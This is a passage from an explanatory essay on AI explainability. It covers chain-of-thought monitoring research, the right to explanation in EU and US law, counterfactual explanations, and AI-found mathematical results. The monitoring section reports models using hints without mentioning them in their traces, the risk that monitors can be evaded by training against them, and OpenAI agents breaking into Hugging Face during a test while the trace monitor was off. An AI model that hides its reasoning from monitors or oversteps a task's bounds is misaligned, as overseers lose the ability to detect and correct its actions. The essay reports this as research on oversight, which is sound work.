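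Finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even on short prompts. Understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours. The researchers can confirm a step they do find by applying the engineer's postcode test inside the network, changing the step and checking whether the answer changes. In the Dallas example, they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

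### When a model has to write in order to think

A trace may still be good enough for oversight. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats it as a scratchpad for work that a model can't do all at once, not as a full account of the model's reasons. A model can use a hint like "a professor says A" without writing anything down, so it's not surprising when the trace omits the hint. Planning sabotage that avoids detection is much harder, and a model would probably have to write some of the plan down.

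METR tested whether models' reasoning traces reveal their use of clues. It attached 131 clues, some simple and others puzzles themselves, to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve, so a correct answer showed that a model had used the clue. It also measured which clues each model could work out without writing down its reasoning. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to work out this way. METR found only three of these runs in which the trace may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

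Another language model then read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on the easy clues, where the traces were often unfaithful.

These figures are impressive, but misbehaviour would be rare in real use. If 100 of every 10,000 runs involved misbehaviour, a monitor this accurate would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 runs without any, so only about one alarm in five would be real. That is manageable if somebody has time to examine all 475 or so flagged runs. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, though its results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

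Newer models show the same pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points for simple hints, with GPT-5.5 the highest, but was at most 5 points when the models had to do arithmetic to decode the hint. Some models may have ignored the harder hints, so the smaller difference doesn't show that they would have mentioned those hints if they had followed them.

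How much a model needs to write depends on the model as well as the task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything, but most of the others could not. Even when models could have decoded a hint silently, they usually decoded it in writing, and no model concealed this more than 30% of the time on any type of hint. Dhoot and Hao suspect that this openness comes from training, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against their monitors.

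Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer another defence of traces, arguing that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, because any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. When they allowed models more computation for their responses, the models mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. Their objection to treating every omission as deception is fair, but it doesn't excuse an explanation that cites income when the postcode decided the case, because that explanation omits the factor the auditor needed to know.

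A trace can also be faithful without helping a monitor judge the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code. Tampering with the internal activity linked to one step of the stated reasoning changed a model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random tampering, so that step probably had some influence. Li and colleagues then gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace and the reference answer, and asked it to grade the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury's grades for one model's analyses were right 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

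In the second experiment, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed. But a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success didn't show that the traces had added anything. Anyone who claims that reading traces makes a model safer should compare it with monitoring the model's behaviour alone.

### Traces that are getting harder to read

METR's argument depends on models having to write out their dangerous reasoning, and the newest models need to write less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what developers had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that its reasoning trace was harder to monitor and that the model could complete a much larger set of tasks without one. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than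 its earlier models, though it still found the traces legible and informative.

Developers made most of these measurements themselves, and outsiders can't easily repeat them or compare companies. Davies and Bearman want every developer to report five indicators, including how faithful the traces are and how much reading them adds to monitoring the model's actions. No developer reports all five, but at least one company has reported each indicator, so the request is reasonable.

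In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents, but it wasn't running. Developers could lose this safeguard if models no longer need to write out their plans, because monitoring the traces might not reveal them.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training made models' traces more informative, even when they had already deteriorated, and also more faithful. Nobody yet knows whether these gains survive further training. Punishing a model for stating bad intentions in its trace is riskier, because the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

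### What a false account is good for

Even when an explanation doesn't describe how a model reached its answer, a reader can still check whether it supports the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum of 36 and 59 with the carrying method taught in school. It hadn't used that method, but the method does show that the answer is 95. Similarly, a mathematical proof is just as valid if the model guessed the theorem first and found the proof afterwards.

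This works only for someone who can judge the argument. In Li and colleagues' study, one model wrote that a program could be attacked because null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make it set aside too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this. A human expert rejected it because the instructions that measure the text and those that copy it stop at the same null character.

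An unfaithful explanation doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do next. An engineer who believed Haiku's account of its addition would look for mistakes in carrying and have no reason to examine the rough estimate, where some of its mistakes probably start. Similarly, every refusal letter from the bank might cite a debt that does justify refusal under the bank's rules, while the postcode decides which indebted applicants get a loan anyway. A loan officer could check each letter against its file and find nothing wrong. Someone would have to change the postcodes and run the applications again to discover their effect.

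## What people affected by a decision are owed

A bank could test its neural network thoroughly, find no interpretable model that predicts as well, and still owe an explanation to the applicants it refuses. If people have a right to reasons, evidence that explanations seldom improve decisions doesn't remove that right.

### Planning and contesting

In 2009, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools and introduced a model that rated teachers to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Kate Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people in this position have a right to reasons.

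She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The right has to protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. She calls the interest here "informed self-advocacy". People need to know an institution's rules to have a say in them, to plan their lives around them, and to contest mistaken or unfair decisions. Someone who hopes to buy a house in three years needs to know now what lenders will look at. But spending those years paying off debts has little point if a clerical error could get the application rejected and nobody would correct it.

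The right holds only against institutions that people can't realistically avoid and that control something important, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. It doesn't cover trivial decisions such as film recommendations.

Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers should describe their main rules, say why those rules are appropriate, and explain what generally helps people meet them. They needn't reconstruct how a system reached each decision. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The system would credit her with $1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income while claiming. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an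 explanation of their own case.

General rules help less when the error is in a single record. An applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's late payments needs to know that late payments counted against her in particular. Vredenburgh partly allows for this, since she thinks lenders owe more personal explanations in societies where people depend heavily on credit.

She also wants people to have free expert help. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

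### Whether fair outcomes and an appeal are enough

Other philosophers doubt that people need a right to explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes matter.

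Outcomes are the better evidence of discrimination, which, as Norvig pointed out, may show only across many decisions. But suppose (with invented figures) that the bank refuses 3,000 people in a year, 100 of them because their records include a stranger's late payments. If these errors are equally common in all groups, comparing the groups' refusal rates will not reveal them.

The bank also offers an appeal. If its letters give no reasons, the 100 applicants whose files contain the error have no more cause to appeal than anyone else. If one in ten refused applicants appeals anyway, staff will review 300 files, of which only about 10 contain the error. If the letters mention three late payments, an applicant who has always paid on time will see that something is wrong. If 80 of the 100 appeal for that reason, the bank can correct 80 errors instead of about 10. The bank could instead review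 all 3,000 files, but its staff might not recognise the mistake, because the applicant is the one who knows that the payments aren't hers.

Reasons are therefore part of what makes an appeal work. But, as Vredenburgh accepts, an explanation can't help someone overturn a decision if they have no way to appeal. People also need explanations to plan. Without one, a correctly refused applicant would have no idea how to get a loan next year, even if the refusal rate were fair and the appeals process perfect.

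Vredenburgh's own example of Kyle Behm shows that people can challenge a decision without being told the reasons for it. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh rightly points out that most people would not have known what to make of the score. But a regulator who routinely compared rejection rates for people with and without mental illness would have helped all of them, including those who never suspected anything.

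### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

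Neither article mentions a right to an explanation, which appears only in the preamble. Taylor described the right's existence as a matter of some legal controversy. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

A phone company refused an Austrian customer, known in the case as CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which didn't match the assessment that led the phone company to refuse her. An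 Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the agency had already told her enough. CK sued again, and a Viennese court asked the European judges what the agency had to disclose.

The judges held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that she could express her view and contest the decision. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from giving an explanation.

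Because of the word "actually", a bank that sends a plausible but unfaithful explanation has not complied, even if the applicant is satisfied. But the applicant may have no way of knowing that the explanation is unfaithful. CK could at least see that a very good score didn't fit a refusal, but she would have had no such clue if she had been given a false explanation that fitted.

The court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person affected may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the protected information even if that person never sees it. The court also held that EU law does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

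These rights may not apply to a loan if an officer genuinely makes the decision and treats the network's 40% as one piece of evidence among several, because the decision is then not solely automated. But in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### The AI Act and its postponed rules

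Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers the loan officer's decision more clearly, because it applies when someone bases a decision on an AI system's output. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* quotes the provision, under which the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be used for one of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 86 does not apply if other EU law already provides the same right.

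The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, wants it to require more than disclosure that a company used AI. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation should enable people to recognise when their rights have been violated, and should include the system's purpose and the specific data it used.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so formally the right has applied since August. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

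Article 86 probably has little practical effect so far, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules begin, unless the systems' designs change significantly after that. Read literally, these provisions put every credit model now in use outside Article 86 until at least December 2027, and a bank that never significantly changed its network could stay exempt permanently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't specify how these provisions affect Article 86, so a court may have to decide.

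### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law imposes a narrower duty, which applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Vredenburgh notes that lenders must give consumers the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision. She contrasts this with American discrimination law, under which an employer has to justify its hiring practices only once there is evidence of a troubling pattern. She thinks the difference makes sense because being refused credit once usually matters more than being rejected by one employer.

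The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. It could write "late payments" without saying how many there were, how much they mattered or what would have changed the result. A reason like that helps CK's American counterpart spot a stranger's debts on her file, but is much less useful for planning what to change.

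Because the duty is in an Act of Congress, federal regulators can change their guidance about AI but can't abolish it.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

The European judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would alter the outcome.

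Let *x* be the applicant's record, *x′* an altered version, *f* the network's prediction and *y′* the prediction she needs. The search looks for

arg min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises altered records whose prediction misses the target, and the second penalises those that differ greatly from the real record. Raising λ gives the first term more weight, and this continues until the search finds a record whose prediction is close enough to the target. For a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to finding the nearest record that would receive the opposite decision.

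Late payments and debts come in different units, so the method divides each change by how much applicants typically vary:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over all facts *k* of |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the middle value when applicants' distances from the median are put in order.

The refused applicant has three late payments, debts equal to 60% of her income and an estimated risk of 40%. Suppose that the bank lends only when the risk is below 25%, and that the typical variation is 1 late payment and 10 percentage points of debt. The engineer runs the network on altered records and finds three that would succeed (these figures are invented, but fit the ones given earlier for this network):

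| Change to the record | Estimated risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments from 3 to 1 | 22.7% | 2 ÷ 1 = 2.0 |
| Debts from 60% to 39% of income | 24.6% | 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1 |
| Late payments from 3 to 2 and debts from 60% to 48% | 24.9% | 1 ÷ 1 + 12 ÷ 10 = 2.2 |

The first is the nearest, so the letter would tell her that she would have got the loan with one late payment instead of three.

The engineer found this out just by running the network repeatedly, so she didn't need to understand its weights. The letter also reveals very little about the weights, which reduces the conflict with trade secrets. The statement is true of the network, because she has seen it give that result. SHAP's 13 points for the debt, by contrast, don't tell the applicant how much to repay.

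However, the applicant can't undo two late payments. If the bank excludes facts that people can't change, the nearest answer is to cut her debts to 39% of her income, which means paying off $10,500 if she earns $50,000. That is useful advice, but excluding those facts would be a mistake if she wanted to contest the decision. If she would have got the loan had only her place of birth been different, she needs to know that precisely because she can't change it. So one search can't serve both of Vredenburgh's main purposes.

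The ranking also depends on the measure of distance. If applicants' debts typically varied by 15 points instead of 10, the second change would have a distance of 1.4 and rank first. If the record contains more facts, the answers can conflict. For example, the applicant might have been approved if she had spent her savings on her debts, or if she had kept the debts and doubled her savings. The bank chooses which answers she sees and may have an interest in the choice. Suppose that either lower debts or a different postcode would have reversed the refusal. If the bank's letter mentioned only the debts, it would be true, but she wouldn't learn about the postcode, the reason she most needed to challenge.

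Even good advice can fail when someone follows it. An applicant might take a better-paid job to raise her income, and the network might then reject her application because she has just changed employer. The bank might also retrain its network before she reapplies. It could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would carry the risk if the economy got worse in the meantime.

Vredenburgh wants people to know what generally causes borrowers to repay, rather than which inputs would change a model's output. The two can differ, as in Lipton's example of raised credit limits. A counterfactual also gives no reason to think 39% is a fair cutoff.

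### The legal case against explanations

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that explanations for end users can't do what reasons do in law. They identify four functions of giving reasons: making decision-makers more careful, helping people challenge decisions, respecting both sides as autonomous human beings, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They find that machine-generated explanations fail at or are unsuitable for the first three, but are very good at strengthening authority.

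They argue mainly that the duty to give reasons works by putting pressure on a person. A judge who has to justify a ruling thinks harder about it and worries about what colleagues and higher courts will say. A network isn't subject to this pressure. A separate method produces the explanation after the network has made its prediction, so the explanation has no influence on the result.

This is true of the network, but people at the bank chose the data, set the threshold and decided to use the system. If they have to put reasons in every refusal letter, they may drop a factor they would be ashamed to print. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence the people around a model. They expect the effect to be small, though nobody seems to have measured it.

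They also doubt that explanations help people to challenge decisions. Most methods produce clues for experts, and their example is a SHAP chart that few applicants could read. But the bank can translate the chart into a sentence about late payments, and the European ruling forbids it to offer only a formula as an explanation. When a case is too complicated to explain this way, Vredenburgh's free experts could help.

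Their worry about conflicting interests is harder to answer. An applicant wants an explanation that will help her overturn the refusal, while the bank would rather give one that ends the matter. Several methods leave the bank enough freedom to choose an explanation that suits it. CK's case supports their worry, since the agency's information pointed towards good credit while the real assessment went against her. The case also suggests a remedy, in which an authority compares explanations with the system itself.

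The applicant's complaint is against the bank. The bank can respect her autonomy by giving her true reasons and listening to her reply, whatever software it uses and even if no machine can respect anyone.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues see the greatest danger in the fourth function. They note that GPT-4 could produce reasonable and coherent explanations even when its answer was nonsense. A polished letter might persuade a wrongly refused applicant that an appeal would be hopeless, much as explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment satisfied people whether or not the answer was right. This is a good reason to forbid letters that merely reassure, but not to withhold explanations altogether, because the applicant would then have even less to appeal against. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that they do not yet offer an alternative.

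Letters could be much harder to abuse if each one named the facts that counted, gave at least one change that would have altered the result, and told the applicant how to appeal. A regulator could then rerun a sample of the applications with those changes and penalise the bank if the letters' claims proved false. It should also change facts the letters left out, such as the postcode, to check whether they affected the result.

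### Duties on the bank, not on the field

These duties fall on organisations that make certain decisions about people. A company that uses a network to translate menus or play chess owes nobody an explanation under them. The bank does owe one, and still would if it replaced the network with a secret scorecard worked out by hand.

What counts as an adequate explanation also depends on what it is used for. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) compares the driver of a partly automated car with the engineers who investigate a crash. The driver may only need to know that the car hasn't noticed a cyclist, while the engineers need a detailed record of every part of the system's decision. A loan applicant is more like the driver, and none of the duties described here require the bank to tell her how the network works inside.

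The law therefore gives researchers a reason to look for explanations that are true, usable and easy to check, but it doesn't make explaining a general aim of AI. If nobody can provide such explanations for a deep network, the bank can comply by no longer using it for loans. Vredenburgh accepts this consequence for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, where people must be able to learn how to meet the rules. The bank might have to go back to a scorecard for loans, perhaps losing a little accuracy, but its developers could still use deep networks to detect card fraud or forecast how much cash its branches will need.

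## When understanding is the result people want

Mathematicians and scientists often want an explanation for its own sake. Even when a proof or an experiment has settled that something is true, they still ask why. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, wants an explanation for a practical purpose, such as contesting the decision.

A mathematician may want to understand why a theorem is true without caring how an AI system found it, because the reasons are the same whoever found it. But when a bank uses a neural network to refuse a loan, the only reasons for the refusal are the ones the bank and its network used, so explaining the refusal means explaining how they reached it.

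Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest test of whether AI can meet a field's goal without helping its members understand. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every line of a formally written proof follows from earlier ones. It can confirm a theorem even if nobody understands the proof.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Some maps lose information. Squaring, for example, turns both 3 and −3 into 9. A quantity called the Jacobian, calculated from the map's rates of change, shows whether the map is reversible close to a given point. For squaring it is 2*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0, and each number just above 0 has the same square as one just below it. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere,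 another map of this kind reverses the whole map.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
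- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Routine algebra confirms that the Jacobian is −2 everywhere. But three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the formulas give −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, then −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, then 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The input can't be recovered from the output, so the conjecture is false for three numbers, though it remains open for two.

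Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof checker Isabelle to confirm that the map is a counterexample. Their entry is dated 20 July, so the question of correctness was settled almost as soon as it came up.

### What Tao's explanation adds

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the check extremely quick but says that the map, written out like this, looks like "a massive miracle". Its formulas go up to degree seven, so the Jacobian could contain terms up to degree 18. That allows 1,329 terms besides the constant (21 × 20 × 19 ÷ 6 − 1), all of which must vanish, but three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total. Anyone can confirm that the terms vanish, but the calculation doesn't show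 why they do.

Other mathematicians had already found geometric explanations. Tao rebuilt the map from something more familiar, the multiplication of polynomials:

1. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, it could have come from three different pairs, because any of the factors could have been the linear polynomial. So the product doesn't determine the pair.
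2. It does determine the pair for someone who already knows it roughly. Suppose the linear polynomial is zero near 1 and the quadratic is zero near 2 and 3. If the product is zero at 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02, the linear factor must be the one that is zero at 1.01. This works as long as the two polynomials never share a zero.
3. Doubling one polynomial and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Tao rules this out by requiring that a number called the resultant, which is zero only when the polynomials share a zero, equals 1.
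4. The remaining pairs form a four-dimensional space, and so do the cubics. Tao keeps only the cubics in a three-dimensional slice. With the right slice, three freely chosen numbers are enough to specify each pair, and the result is essentially Alpöge's map.

This explains why the three inputs give the same output. Under Tao's formulas, the output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic *v*(*u* − *v*/2)(*u* + *v*/2), and each input corresponds to choosing one of its three factors as the linear polynomial.

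Tao still has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why the right slice works, and uses calculation for that step. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gave an explanation that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) used the geometry to construct counterexamples in every higher dimension, with arbitrarily many inputs sharing an output. Its explicit examples in four and five dimensions are not just the original map with extra coordinates attached. Understanding the first counterexample therefore helped to produce new ones, which merely confirming it could not have done.

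*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* records that one of the earliest geometric explanations, a comment by Andy Jiang the day after the announcement, was also found using AI. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) therefore generalise too far in *Jacobian Conjecture* when they complain that AI systems provide no explanations for their answers.

### A proof that experts could not read

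Anyone with some algebra can check Alpöge's map by hand. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), released on 26 October 2026, was much harder to follow. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the minimum number of steps.

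*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's exponent as roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero, so no fixed *c* can be right, but it shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches and still 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, another proof checker. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, Lean verifies a different theorem from the one intended. A person therefore has to read at least the formal statement. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did so and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound. He also worked out that the algorithm tries every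 combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which OpenAI's paper doesn't mention. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle big enough for the algorithm to save any time.

OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. They plan to produce a proof that people can read in full, hold an online review by the end of the year and meet in person in 2027.

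Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, giving up the best bound to do so. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with what they call an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites alongside the two AI papers.

Some of the follow-up work seems to have needed very little understanding of the proof. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) wanted to repair the hundreds or thousands of results that had assumed ETH. They show that an older hypothesis, from 1990, can replace ETH in the usual kind of argument. The older hypothesis is equivalent to ruling out running times such as 2^(*n*^0.99). The new algorithm doesn't contradict it, because the algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential. For this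 purpose, knowing how fast the new algorithm runs was enough.

### Thurston and the aim of mathematics

Even a person can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

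*On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1993 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, argued that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. His evidence included the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof relied on a huge computer calculation and caused controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and came from a wish to understand the proof. He compared it to the experience of people who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and discover that they didn't really want it.

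He also described how his own success had damaged a field. As a young man he proved a string of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a style that was hard to follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject and graduate students had stopped studying it, though Thurston believed many good questions remained. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes explaining how he thought to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

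Thurston had a stake in this argument because his essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote the essay without this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his account but said that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and from the need for proofs in the written record.

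Proof checkers have weakened one part of Thurston's case. He held that mathematics is reliable because people think critically about its ideas, and that formal proofs were out of reach and mostly irrelevant for the time being. Formal proofs are now within reach, and a theorem can be reliable before anyone has thought about the ideas in its proof. But this doesn't affect his claim that mathematicians want understanding. Hardly anyone doubted the refutation of ETH, yet people rushed to simplify it, which supports his claim in the same way as the four-colour dispute.

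AI can establish which mathematical statements are true without giving mathematicians any understanding. That is enough if truth is the goal of mathematics, but if the goal is understanding, as Thurston argued, an unread proof is unfinished work. The amount of such work has suddenly grown, with OpenAI releasing 712 papers on 6 October alone. Letovsky (2026) reports in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that some people have reacted to OpenAI's proofs with concern that they give no insight. The inventors of ETH were there to study its refutation, but nobody may ever read an obscure result.

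AI may help here too. Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of another of OpenAI's proofs and got one. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs and instead trusted colleagues who had read them. Mathematicians have long relied on each other this way, but it requires someone to have understood the proof.

### Physics without understanding

Physicists have nothing like a proof checker, so they can't separate correctness from understanding as neatly. But in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) argues that physics can advance even if humans don't understand the AI it uses. His example is the top quark, which is unstable, so physicists have to identify it from its decay products. They traditionally look for signs such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions,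 with no knowledge of the theory, does significantly better. Researchers can extract some familiar quantities from the network, but Schwartz says the network always outperforms those quantities alone, and he expects the gap to grow.

He thinks machines may come to use concepts that people can never grasp. By his rough estimate, language models were growing tenfold each year, while human ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple in size. He sees no more reason to expect machines to explain everything to people than to expect people to teach calculus to a cat. He looks forward to reading AI research that advances "beyond my cognitive horizon".

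In *On interpretability in AI*, the physicist Anna Golubeva (2022) replies that she disagrees "maximally". She argues that if scientists don't understand what determines a model's output, they can either use it only where they already have answers to check it against, which is not enough for science, or take a risk she considers unacceptable. Her example is an X-ray model that relied on laboratory markers in the margins of its images, much like the networks that learned to recognise the hospital. When Schwartz asks why machines should be able to explain things to people, she answers, "Because we build these machines." She also rejects the comparison with evolution, because AI doesn't evolve independently.

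That answer doesn't fully prove her point, since engineers build a network's training process but don't choose its weights. Her worry about reliability is stronger, because if the simulated collisions differ from real ones, the network may learn the simulation's mistakes. Real collisions don't come with labels that would reveal those mistakes, though tests can catch some of them.

Schwartz's prediction has held up only moderately well so far. AI now produces original research of the kind he was waiting for, and Golubeva's 2022 doubts that language models could write a coherent scientific paper are out of date. But people have been able to understand the mathematics AI produced in 2026. They explained the Jacobian counterexample within days by multiplying polynomials. Perhaps these were the easy cases, and results that are harder to explain will follow.

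The top-quark network also differs from a proof in that it offers only a better way to sort collisions. Peng complained in 2017 that people learn nothing from such models about the data or the process that produced them. But physicists could still use the network to collect a cleaner sample of top quarks and measure their properties, which would help them understand the quark even if nobody understood how the network worked.

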